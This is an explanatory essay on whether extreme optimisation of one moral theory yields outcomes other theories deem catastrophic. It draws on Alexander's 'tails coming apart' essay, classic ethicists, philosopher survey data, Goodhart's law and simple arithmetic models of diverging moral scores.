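# Does extreme optimisation of one moral theory produce outcomes that other moral theories find catastrophic?

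## The argument and its terms

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or outcomes good. People who hold different theories still agree about most everyday moral questions. A utilitarian, a devout Christian and a believer in natural rights will all condemn a man who robs a beggar, though for different reasons. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a 2018 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, that this agreement holds only in familiar situations. He suggested that if someone had enough power to remake the world by one theory alone, the result might appal everyone who holds another.

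### Alexander's essay

The essay begins by observing that the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip, even though the two kinds of strength are closely correlated. Alexander applies this to the meaning of words. The Scandinavian countries come out happiest when people score their lives from 0 to 10, Latin America when they report how much positive emotion they feel, and Africa when they report how meaningful their lives are. Yet nobody doubts that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. A child learns the word "happy" from clear examples like this, which fit more than one definition. Two people can therefore have slightly different concepts of happiness for years and notice only when they compare countries such as Finland and Costa Rica.

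Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Everyone learned it from cases such as stealing from the poor and giving to charity, and a theory sounds plausible in good part because it fits those cases. He then takes three theories to their extremes. Utilitarianism produces a universe full of rats on heroin, and religious morality puts everyone inside giant jewelled cubes, praising God without pause. Deontology, the morality of rules, obliges everybody to be a libertarian. These are half jokes, and he argues for none of them in detail. The third also fits oddly with the other two, since libertarianism is a political programme that people support today, and a libertarian society would still contain recognisable human lives.

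Alexander takes his names for the familiar and extreme regions, Mediocristan and Extremistan, from Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk. *Taleb's Concepts of Mediocristan and Extremistan*, a summary for students, gives Taleb's illustration. If you gather a thousand people in a stadium and add the heaviest person you can think of, he will account for about half a per cent of the total weight. If you instead add Bill Gates, whose fortune Taleb put near $80 billion, he will own about 99.9 per cent of the total wealth. Weight belongs to Mediocristan and wealth to Extremistan, and anyone who applies methods suited to the first in the second will be greatly surprised. Alexander uses the names more loosely. His Mediocristan is the region of ordinary cases, where a concept such as "happy" or "good" is easy to apply, and his Extremistan is the region where the parts of the concept no longer occur together.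 Taleb's distinction does not concern rival standards, but both uses carry the warning that long experience of one region is a poor guide to the other.

Towards the end, Alexander begins to doubt his own statistical comparison. People with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, but a universe of nervous tissue in a state of euphoria is not even close to second-best from a religious point of view; he calls it "completely abominable". So he switches to a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. The lines share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, and a passenger can board whichever train comes. Past West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. The map is a better comparison in an important respect, because a passenger who has ridden only the shared stretch cannot tell how far apart the last stops are.

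The same split can occur inside one person. Alexander describes his own moral sense as an instruction to follow the Red, Green and Yellow Lines at once, which is easy while they share a track and impossible after they diverge. In his example, utilitarianism gives tolerable advice while it is hard to create or destroy people. Once that becomes easy, the theory divides into a version that favours creating ever more people and a version that opposes creating any, and both seem awful to him. He concludes that any moral rule, followed without limit, will conflict with much of what people mean by morality, though he regards this as a difficulty only for those who, like him, think that morality depends on human attitudes.

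Alexander says he makes no claim to originality, and at least two earlier writers warned against pursuing one value without the others. Chesterton (1908), in *Orthodoxy*, complained that the modern world was full of Christian virtues that had gone mad through isolation from one another, so that some men pursued truth without pity and others pity without truth. C. S. Lewis, in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), used the Chinese word *Tao* for the traditional morality he found in many civilisations, and held that every new ideology takes one part of it, such as the duty to feed people or the duty to posterity, and gives that part too much weight relative to the rest. Lewis also imagined a generation with the power to shape all its descendants as it pleased. Those planners have given up every moral standard and act on impulse, whereas the person in Alexander's argument sincerely follows a moral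 theory. This makes Alexander's case harder, because nobody can blame the result on bad faith.

### The main theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of someone who plainly needs help. A utilitarian will say that helping maximises well-being. A deontologist will appeal to a rule, perhaps the golden rule of treating others as one would wish to be treated. A virtue ethicist will say that helping is what a charitable person does. All three help, but they differ in what they take to be fundamental.

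Utilitarianism is the leading example of consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine whether an act is right. In the classic version held by Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, an act is right only if no other act open to the agent would yield a greater balance of pleasure over pain, with everyone's pleasure and pain counted equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides this view into eleven claims and notes that a theorist can accept some and reject others. Alexander's rats example depends on several of them together: that pleasure is the only good, that the total is what matters, and that an animal's pleasure counts in the same way as a person's.

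Deontology is the family of theories that judge choices by their conformity to moral norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), its most familiar forms hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. Deontologists usually add permissions, so a parent may save her own child even when she could save two children of strangers instead.

Virtue ethics, whose founders include Aristotle and Confucius, starts from character. A virtue such as honesty is a settled disposition to notice, feel and act in certain ways, and it needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a given situation. A virtue ethicist can say that someone who is generous or honest "to a fault" has only the beginnings of the virtue, because they lack this wisdom. Alexander gives no extreme for virtue ethics, and it is hard to say what one would look like,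 since practical wisdom is meant to prevent excess.

Religious ethics is a wider and looser group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) describes one well-known form, in which everyday duties not to steal or murder bind people because God has commanded obedience to them. Some philosophers who believe in God reject this account. A theory of commands leads to the jewelled cubes only if one adds the belief that God values worship above everything else a person could do.

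### The argument in steps

Alexander wrote an essay and not a proof. His argument, with a practical conclusion added, comes to this:

1. In ordinary cases, meaning choices of the familiar kind that people make with limited power, the main moral theories recommend much the same conduct.
2. This agreement depends on the circumstances in which people have so far had to act.
3. Extreme optimisation, the use of very great power to bring the world as close as possible to what one theory ranks highest, leaves those circumstances behind.
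4. The theories' ideal worlds, the attainable outcomes that each ranks highest, then differ greatly.
5. Each theory's ideal world is catastrophic by the standards of the others.

Conclusion: nobody should use a single moral theory to optimise the world.

The fourth premise does not follow from the third. Leaving familiar ground removes a reason to expect the theories to agree, but it does not give a reason to expect them to disagree. So someone has to work out what each theory's ideal world would contain. The fifth premise requires even more. Each of the four kinds of theory has its own ideal world, which must be condemned under the other three, making twelve verdicts in all. Alexander spells out one of them, the religious verdict on the universe of euphoric tissue.

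The argument also has a gap between its fifth premise and its conclusion. A utilitarian who is certain of her theory can accept all five premises and carry on, because she thinks the horror of people with false moral views is no reason to make the world worse. To give her a reason to stop, the argument needs another premise, perhaps that her theory may be false, or that she has a duty not to override people who reject it. Alexander supplies neither, and he does not draw the practical conclusion himself. A reader called "sconn" drew it in a comment beneath the essay, advising people to keep to things that at least a few moral systems agree are good, because nobody can be sure that a theory will still work in extreme cases. Another reader, "Simon_Jester", replied that this is excellent advice for almost anyone who lacks the power to do otherwise, which is everyone now alive, and that the difficulty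 arises when we consider a being who has that power.

### Three meanings of "catastrophic"

The fifth premise can mean very different things, depending on how bad an outcome has to be to count as a catastrophe. A theory might, for example, give the present world 10 points and its own ideal world a million.

A *shortfall* is an outcome that is good according to a theory, but less good than that theory's ideal world. It might score 900,000. For a utilitarian, an example could be a world full of delighted people who spend one day in ten on religious duties that bring them no pleasure.

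*Near-total loss* is an outcome that, according to a moral theory, keeps the value that already exists but misses most of the value that was attainable. It might score 50. Suppose that humanity lives in peace and comfort on Earth and, out of reverence for the heavens, never settles anywhere else. A utilitarian who hoped for happy lives around a billion stars would judge that the world had lost nothing of value and was five times as good as before, but that it had missed 99.995 per cent of the value it could have had.

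*Outright harm* is an outcome that a theory ranks below the world as it was before the optimisation began, which has a score of 10. For a religious believer, the universe of euphoric tissue is worse than today's world, with all its sins, because nobody remains in it who could pray, keep a promise or forgive an enemy.

Alexander contrasts the second-best with the abominable but leaves out the middle case, which is the one most likely to cause confusion. Whether that case counts as a catastrophe depends on whether it is compared with the past or with what might have been. On the mildest reading, the fifth premise is close to trivial, because optimising one theory will usually produce at least a shortfall by the standards of any theory with a different ideal world. The premise then hardly supports the conclusion, since an optimiser who leaves everybody else at 900,000 has benefited them enormously.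 The conclusion would have real force if every theory judged the outcome outright harmful, but a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence of that in each of the twelve cases.

### Ranking outcomes and judging acts

All of this treats a moral theory as a way of scoring worlds. That suits consequentialists, who hold that value lies in states of affairs and judge a choice by what it brings about. It suits deontologists much less well. In a standard example, a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. A deontologist may agree that five survivors and one death make a better outcome than one survivor and five deaths, but still say that the surgeon must not kill the healthy patient, because ranking the outcomes does not settle whether the act is permissible.

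A deontological theory also cannot be turned into a scoring device by counting wrongful acts and trying to keep the number low. On the familiar deontological view, an agent may not commit a murder even to prevent several others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each agent is to obey the norms, not to maximise obedience to them. Some philosophers do treat violations of rights as bad outcomes and aim to minimise the total. Robert Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". It is a form of consequentialism and, like other forms, has an ideal world.

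A strict deontologist may have no ideal world. Her rules forbid certain ways of acting, and many different worlds could come about without anyone breaking them. She can still object to extreme optimisation, but her objection may be to the optimiser's methods. If everyone freely chose a life of chemical bliss, she would have no complaint under her rules against force and fraud, however sad she found it. She would call it a grave wrong if a benevolent tyrant forced everyone into a world of art, friendship and good health, even if she admitted that the people in it were better off than before.

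## Why moral theories agree in ordinary cases

The argument's first two premises are that the main moral theories agree in ordinary cases and that they agree because of people's circumstances. The second is harder to check because it is about the cause of the agreement. The agreement may well survive a great increase in human power if the theories agree because they have all come close to the same moral truth, but it may not if they agree because of how people happen to live now.

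### Three explanations of the agreement

Alexander's explanation, on Slate Star Codex, is that a theory seems plausible when it fits judgements that everyone already shares. The history of ethics gives this some support. Critics of utilitarianism have long asked whether a sheriff should hang an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. Some utilitarians reply that the truth would get out and destroy trust in the law, while others amend the theory to assess general rules instead of single acts. Hardly any conclude that sheriffs should hang innocent men in practice. If Alexander's explanation is right, theories should agree most where nearly everyone already had a firm judgement, and could differ widely where people were divided or had not formed a judgement.

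Another explanation is that some goods are useful for almost any purpose. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives health, wealth and autonomy as examples. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) makes the same point about three accounts of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only conscious experience matters, preference-satisfactionists think that people benefit from getting what they want, and objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship. All three will usually favour curing a child of malaria, since she will suffer less, get more of what she wants and be able to go to school. If this explanation is right, people with different final aims should agree about clinics and schools but disagree about things that only one of those aims supports, such as a ban on Sunday trading. Their agreement should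 also weaken once the shared goods are plentiful.

People also have reasons to conform, since voicing very unusual moral views risks disapproval and makes it harder to trade or work with others. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the federal government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of the practice. So pressure can eventually produce sincere agreement as well as pretence. If this explanation is right, people who need nobody's cooperation will drift away from common morality, and anyone capable of extreme optimisation would be in that position. But it explains agreement among the public better than agreement among philosophers, who can make a career out of defending a shocking conclusion.

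All three explanations could be true at once, and each supports the second premise. Firm shared judgements, scarce goods and dependence on other people are features of life so far.

### Utilitarian accounts of common sense

Utilitarians had a particular need to explain why their theory agrees with ordinary morality, because critics said it would permit any useful lie or theft. Mill answered in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that nobody has to calculate the consequences of each act from scratch, because people have learned over many centuries which kinds of conduct tend to make others miserable. The familiar rules against murder and theft, which he called secondary principles, are based on that experience. He compared them to the almanac that a sailor takes to sea with the astronomical calculations already done, and said that people need to appeal directly to the greatest happiness only when secondary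 principles conflict. Mill also claimed that every school of thought, including those of his opponents, admits that effects on happiness are an important and even "predominant consideration in many of the details of morals".

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick went through the rules of common-sense morality one at a time and argued that they are unconsciously utilitarian. For example, people generally believe that promises should be kept. But they excuse a promise obtained by fraud or force, and they are unsure about one that would now do serious harm because circumstances have changed. A utilitarian can explain the rule, the exception and the uncertainty by the good that keeping promises does and the cases in which it stops doing good. Sidgwick thought that the same held for most other duties, and that people naturally turn to consequences when a rule is vague.

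Sidgwick admitted that common-sense morality fits utilitarianism only roughly. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, an article on an introductory website about utilitarianism, lists several points where ordinary moral thinking departs from the theory, including impartiality between people and the demand to do as much good as possible. Few people blame a mother who buys her son a bicycle with money that could have paid for a stranger's operation. Defenders of other theories can also claim that common sense unconsciously follows their theory. Kant believed that ordinary people already used his supreme principle of morality without stating it. If common sense can be read as either unconscious utilitarianism or unconscious Kantianism, then fitting it is weak evidence about which theory is true, or about what either would require in unfamiliar conditions.

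R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), divided moral thought into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules they learned as children and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they ask which rules are worth teaching and what to do when rules conflict. Hare argued that sound thinking at this level is utilitarian. He imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, who can work out the best act on every occasion and so doesn't need rules. He also imagined a "prole", who cannot think critically and depends entirely on rules. Real people are a mixture of the two, and they need rules because they are short of time, poorly informed and inclined to make exceptions in their own favour.

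Hare meant this as a defence of utilitarianism, but it also supports the second premise of the argument against extreme optimisation. On his account, a utilitarian keeps promises and refuses to steal much as a Kantian does because both are limited human beings. The archangel would break a promise whenever doing so was best. A person who acquired vast power and excellent foresight would become somewhat more like the archangel, and would lose the utilitarian reasons for behaving like everyone else.

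### Parfit's claim that the theories converge

Derek Parfit gave the most ambitious argument that agreement between theories goes deeper than this. In *On What Matters* (2011) he considered three theories that most philosophers treat as rivals. Kantians say that people should act on principles that they could will everyone to accept. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon say that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists say that people should follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. Parfit argued that the best versions of all three lead to the same principles, and that their defenders have been "climbing the same mountain on different sides". In simplified form, his argument runs as follows:

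1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that every person could rationally choose for everybody to accept. This is Parfit's revision of Kant.
2. There are some principles whose acceptance by everybody would make things go best.
3. Considered impartially, everyone has most reason to choose those principles.
4. Nobody has personal reasons against choosing them that decisively outweigh the impartial ones.
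5. There are no significantly different principles that everyone could rationally choose.
6. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best, as rule consequentialists say.

Parfit then extended his argument to contractualism. If the best principles are the only ones that everybody could rationally choose, then somebody has a strong objection to any other set. Nobody has an equally strong objection to the best principles, so nobody could reasonably reject them.

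Much of the argument depends on the fourth step, because some people will do badly under the best principles and may even die. Parfit replied that a person could rationally give up her life to save several strangers, even though she could also rationally refuse. Susan Wolf, in a commentary in the book's second volume, objected that this leaves out respect for a person's own choices, which is central to Kantian ethics. A woman who could rationally have agreed to a sacrifice may in fact have refused, and Wolf thought that a theory based only on what she could have agreed to does not take her refusal seriously enough.

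Even if Parfit is right, he has not shown that the theories share an ideal world. His conclusion does not cover utilitarians who judge each act by its own consequences, and he did not try to include religious ethics or virtue ethics. The second step of his argument also relies on some view of which outcomes are best. Two philosophers could accept the whole argument but use its formula to justify different principles, because they disagree about whether a world of uniform bliss is better than a world of knowledge and friendship.

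### The National Commission

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin described a different kind of agreement in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In 1974 the United States Congress created a National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, after the public learned that government doctors had left black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis in order to study the disease. The commission's eleven members, who held a variety of religious and secular views, included scientists, lawyers and ethicists. They had to say when researchers may experiment on children, prisoners and other people who cannot easily refuse. Jonsen was a commissioner, and Toulmin was a consultant to the commission.

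Jonsen and Toulmin report that the members usually agreed when they discussed particular kinds of case. They could say, for example, that a certain risk was acceptable for a sick child who might benefit, but not for a healthy child who could not. But Catholic members gave different reasons from secular members, as one would expect. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the members' confidence came from the cases, not from a general principle. This fits Alexander's explanation, since it suggests that people judge cases first and look for theories afterwards.

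However, this account comes from two participants, in a book written to defend reasoning from cases. The commission's members also had a strong incentive to agree, because a divided commission would have had less influence on Congress. They did eventually endorse three general principles in the *Belmont Report* of 1979: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. They also failed to agree on one subject, research on fetuses that were about to be aborted. The commission allowed some of this research, but one commissioner, the lawyer David Louisell, published a dissent arguing that this sacrificed innocent human life to a supposed social need.

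### Disagreement in ordinary life

Abortion is an awkward case for the first premise because having one requires no unusual power. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey sent to 7,685 academic philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed it. About 82 per cent of those who answered the question thought abortion in the first three months permissible in the absence of special circumstances, and 13 per cent thought it impermissible. Philosophers who believed in God were much less likely to accept abortion (the correlation was −0.65, where −1 would be perfect opposition). Only 19 per cent of respondents were inclined to believe in God, so the large majority who accepted abortion may reflect who answered more than agreement between religious and secular ethics.

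The same philosophers disagreed about eating animals. Forty-eight per cent thought it permissible to eat meat and other animal products in ordinary circumstances, while 27 per cent rejected only meat and 18 per cent rejected all animal products. Specialists in ethics gave similar answers, with 49 per cent rejecting meat or all animal products, against 45 per cent of the whole group. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals each year may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If so, even people who agree about theft and murder are divided over whether the world has improved in recent centuries.

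Giving to charity was one of Alexander's examples of something that every theory approves, but Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) showed how much theories can disagree about it. Singer argued that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should therefore wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer said that neither distance nor the presence of other possible rescuers makes a moral difference, so the rich owe the same help to starving strangers. On the strong version of his principle, they should keep giving until they would lose as much as the recipients gain. Most deontologists agree that the child should be rescued but reject this conclusion, because they think that people may spend much of their money on their own lives and families.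 Almost everyone agrees that giving is good, but Singer thinks it is wrong to buy a new coat instead of giving, while common-sense morality permits it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill collect what people with different outlooks regard as moral catastrophes in the present world:

| Outlook | What has gone badly wrong |
|---|---|
| Most religious views | Most people follow the wrong faith or none, and spiritual values are in decline |
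| Conservative morality | Sex before marriage is normal, marriage and birth rates are falling, and gambling and drug use are common |
| Pro-life ethics | Women have over 70 million abortions a year, more than 100 times the number of homicides |
| Cosmopolitan ethics | Millions of children die each year from diseases that are easy to prevent, and immigration laws restrict freedom and make the world poorer |
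| Environmentalism | People are changing the climate, destroying ecosystems and driving species to extinction |
| Communism and some kinds of socialism | Capitalism brings extreme inequality and alienates workers |

They argue that people with each of these outlooks see the world as deeply flawed and think modern society has lost a significant fraction of its potential value. They do not claim that these people think the world is getting worse, or that they would prefer extinction.

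The table makes the disagreement look somewhat greater than it is. The rows mostly do not contradict each other, and a Catholic could sincerely lament abortion, child deaths and climate change. People often disagree about which of these matters most. Some disputes are also about facts. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. The outlooks in the table are also mostly causes or political movements, which do not match the main moral theories one to one. Some utilitarians are socialists, for example, and others defend free markets. But some of the conflicts are direct. A devout missionary and a convinced atheist cannot both be pleased with the same trend in church attendance.

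### Philosophers and the trolley cases

The survey also allows a more direct comparison between respondents' moral theories and their verdicts. Bourget and Chalmers found no dominant theory, with 37 per cent of respondents accepting or leaning towards virtue ethics, 32 per cent towards deontology and 31 per cent towards consequentialism. These figures overlap because about 15 per cent endorsed some combination.

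The respondents then considered two trolley cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Sixty-three per cent said that one ought to divert it and 13 per cent that one ought not; the rest were undecided or gave another answer. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Here 22 per cent said to push him and 56 per cent said not to. According to the survey's detailed results on the PhilPeople website, 1,401 people took a side on both cases. Of these, 690 would divert the trolley but not push the man, 370 would do both, 334 would do neither, and seven would push the man but not divert the trolley.

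Philosophers' moral theories clearly affected their answers to the footbridge case but were far from determining them. Among consequentialists who took a side, PhilPeople counts 230 who would push and 252 who would not. Among those who rejected consequentialism, 115 out of 845 would push, or about 14 per cent. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* mentions a similar pattern in a separate study of 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy. About half of the consequentialists in the PhilPeople data refused to sacrifice one life to save five. Some may have been following a rule, as Mill and Hare recommended, and others may have been unable to believe what their theory implied, but the survey did not collect their reasons.

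The judgements also depended on the order in which philosophers saw the cases. Among those who would not push the man, 84 per cent would divert the trolley if they had seen the switch case first, but only 67 per cent if they had seen the footbridge first. If theories agree because they all fit the same firm judgements, these judgements are too unstable to produce that agreement. The trolley cases are a somewhat unfair test of the first premise, however, because philosophers use them precisely to set saving more lives against not harming anyone, and would learn little from cases with obvious answers.

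The first premise holds only in a narrower form than Alexander's. The main theories condemn most plain wrongs, such as murder, theft and fraud, when one person commits them against another for private gain. They also approve of helping people in serious need when the cost is small. But they disagree about whether fetuses and animals have the same protection as the rest of us, how much the rich must give up, and whether anyone may harm one person to save several. These are familiar choices made with very limited power, so extreme conditions don't explain all of the conflict between theories.

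## Why small differences grow under strong optimisation

Two theories that rank ordinary choices almost identically may still have very different ideal worlds. How much one theory's followers would lose in the other's ideal world depends on why the rankings differ, as the simple arithmetic models below illustrate. In each model, someone with great power optimises the world according to theory A, and a follower of theory B then scores the result.

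### Correlated scores

Alexander took his title and starting point from *Why the tails come apart*, an essay Gregory Lewis posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2014. Lewis observed that people at the extreme of one quality are seldom at the extreme of another, even when the two usually go together. Players in the NBA, the top American basketball league, average about 6 feet 7 inches, but many thousands of taller American men do not play in it. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time.

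One explanation is that too much of a useful trait can be a drawback. A very tall man, for example, may be slow to turn. Lewis thought such trade-offs were common but doubted that they could explain a pattern found almost everywhere. His own explanation doesn't require them. If you plot basketball skill against height for many people, the dots form a cloud shaped roughly like a tilted ellipse, which is thinner when the correlation is stronger. Because the end of the ellipse is rounded, the dot for the tallest person, furthest to the right, lies a little below the top of the cloud, and the dot for the best player, at the top, lies a little to the left of the right edge.

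Lewis also gave a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated and each follow a bell curve. If a population has ten people four standard deviations (a measure of spread) above average in intelligence, it will have roughly 500 at three. The ten will probably be of ordinary conscientiousness, but a few of the 500 will also be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and they will be richer than the ten.

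The same reasoning applies to moral theories. Suppose that A and B each give a score to every possible world, that both sets of scores follow the bell curve, and that the correlation between them is 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The expected best score among many worlds has no exact formula, as the independent writer Gwern notes, but computers can approximate it closely. If the optimiser can choose from 1,000 worlds, A's favourite will score about 3.24 standard deviations above average by A's standard. By B's standard it will score 0.9 times as much on average, or 2.92. With a million worlds to choose from, the figures are about 4.86 and 4.38. (Lewis states this rule for R-squared, which is the square of the correlation, but it holds for the correlation itself.)

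The gap grows from about a third of a standard deviation to about a half. Followers of B suffer what the report calls a shortfall, but it is small, because only about six of the million worlds would typically score above 4.38 by their standard. They also get 90 per cent of the way from an average world to their own favourite, and this percentage stays the same however many worlds there are.

Weaker correlations make the shortfall larger. At a correlation of 0.5, followers of B get half of the way from an average world to their favourite, and at zero they get an average world. A's favourite will tend to be worse than average for them only if the correlation is negative, which would mean the two theories usually disagreed in ordinary cases too.

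This is why the comparison stopped working when Alexander turned to the universe of euphoric tissue. "Simon_Jester", the Slate Star Codex commenter mentioned earlier, tried to rescue it by supposing a correlation close to zero. He wrote that one person asked to name the strongest man might choose the boxer Mike Tyson for his muscles, while another might choose Fred Rogers, the gentle presenter of a children's television programme, for his conscience. But a correlation of zero would only make Rogers an average fighter, not the weakest man in America.

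The model fits disagreements between people who value the same things but weigh them differently. In Alexander's example, one person scores Finland 5 and Costa Rica 4 for happiness, while another scores Finland 4.5 and Costa Rica 5. A government that maximised either measure would still produce a country that is happy by the other.

### Goodhart's law

Economists know a related problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of universities that want good scientists and count citations instead. The law usually concerns people who pursue a substitute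 for what they want. A follower of theory A pursues exactly what she wants, but the mathematics is the same if we treat A's score as the measure and B's score as the goal.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, distinguishes several forms of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. Lewis's ellipse is another example. The coach can correct for this fairly simply by expecting tall recruits to be somewhat less good than their height suggests. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads outside the range in which the correlation held. This is harder to anticipate, because the relationship can change sharply without any warning sign in the familiar range.

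Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, worked out some conditions under which Goodhart's law is harmless. They treat the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and calculate what happens to the goal as the measure rises without limit. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal also rises without limit. In the example above, their formula gives B's followers the same 0.9 of A's score.

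Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. They also prove that the correlation between measure and goal shrinks towards zero among the selected options. In the example, it falls from 0.9 among all worlds to below 0.4 among A's top one in a million. Followers of A and B could therefore disagree strongly over which of these worlds to choose, although nearly all of them are very good by both standards.

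The results are much worse if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, with extreme values far more common than on a bell curve, as with large fortunes. A very high score on the measure is then more likely to come from an enormous discrepancy than from an excellent result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a heavy-tailed discrepancy combined with a goal limited to values between 0 and 1. As selection becomes stricter, the goal first improves, then falls back to its average without selection. By their rough rule, if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

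They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user, whose designers underestimate how addictive the content is. They compared 100,000 versions of the program, and the correlation between the designers' measure and the user's real satisfaction was 0.8. The best version for the user scored 56,539 on real satisfaction, while the version ranked highest on the designers' measure scored 986.

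The result is even worse for the goal if the discrepancy tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which optimising the measure pushes the goal to its minimum, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang give one in which the goal has no minimum and keeps falling forever. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, so tail thickness alone does not determine how fast the goal falls.

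*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that the relative thickness of the two tails seems to matter most, but adds that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Nobody knows how the scores of real moral theories are distributed over possible worlds, so these results cannot show that A's ideal world would be terrible for followers of B. They do show that a high correlation in ordinary cases does not rule this out, and that the danger comes from disagreements that can grow much larger than anything the theories agree about.

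### Shared goods that run out

Two moral theories can agree on how to use scarce resources but disagree once resources are plentiful. Suppose A is a hedonist theory that values bliss, and B is a religious theory that values worship. Both also value health, which makes people happier and lets them attend services. Each theory gains 2 points per unit of resources spent on health, up to 40 units, when everyone is as healthy as they can be. Beyond that, A gains 1 point per unit spent on bliss, and B gains 1 point per unit spent on worship. Neither gains anything from the other's final good.

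| Units of resources | B's score if A's followers decide | B's score if B's followers decide | Share of B's possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| 100 | 80 | 140 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 1,040 | 7.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 80 | 1,000,040 | 0.008% |

In a society with ten units, hedonists and believers would build the same hospitals, and might conclude that their dispute about the purpose of life made no practical difference. With a million units, A's ideal world contains almost nothing that B's followers hoped for. By B's standard, this is a near-total loss but not outright harm, because everyone is still healthy and B's score never falls.

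The disagreement between the theories was fully present from the start, but it began to affect people's choices only when there were no hospitals left to build, and it then affected nearly all of them. If followers of B also valued bliss at 0.9 points per unit, A's ideal world with 1,000 units would give them 944 of a possible 1,040 points, which would again be a shortfall.

A small difference on A's side, however, can cause a near-total loss for B. If followers of A value worship at 0.99 points per unit and bliss at 1, they still put every spare unit into bliss, and B's score stays at 80. A strict optimiser always acts on a preference this slight, whereas people with limited power often give it up to stay on good terms with their neighbours.

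In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect agreement about goods such as health to break down once people have all they can use and turn to what they value for its own sake. They imagine two moral views whose followers each list improvements in order of priority. Both lists may begin with curing the easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Further down, the lists have nothing in common, and reaching a future that the first view considers nearly ideal rules out any future that the second view would consider nearly ideal.

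Moorhouse and MacAskill's main example contrasts hedonists with preference-satisfactionists. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might come to resemble uniform bliss, with fewer and fewer meaningful desires to satisfy. They suggest that such a life might eventually start to get worse on the preference view, which would be more serious than anything in the table.

They add that people have so far done very little moral reflection. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, whatever directions they took. If they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. Anyone who thinks careful reflection leads people to the moral truth will reject that assumption.

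The arithmetic also assumes that extra resources eventually stop adding to shared goods but keep adding to final goods. A critic could deny this. One population can only be so healthy, but spare resources could support more people, and a utilitarian and a Catholic might both welcome more healthy, happy lives. If health in the model could absorb a million units instead of 40, the two theories would favour the same allocation at every resource level in the table. But this agreement would last only while ordinary human lives remained the most resource-efficient source of what A's followers value. The table also assumes that the value of worship keeps growing in proportion to resources, which would not hold for the highest good in many theories.

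### Competition for what already exists

In the table, followers of A never take away anything that followers of B already have. Suppose instead that the present world has 50 units, of which 40 go to health and 10 support existing churches and monasteries. B's score is 90. Followers of A then acquire 950 more units and a technique for producing bliss directly, without healthy bodies, at 3 points per unit. They valued health only as a means to pleasure, and a unit spent on health now gives them 2 points when it could give 3 if spent on bliss.

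They can leave the hospitals and monasteries alone and score 2,930, or convert everything to bliss and score 3,000. A strict optimiser converts everything, which raises A's score by about 2 per cent but does outright harm by B's measure, cutting its score from 90 to zero. With a million units, converting everything would raise A's score by about 0.002 per cent, and a strict optimiser would still do it.

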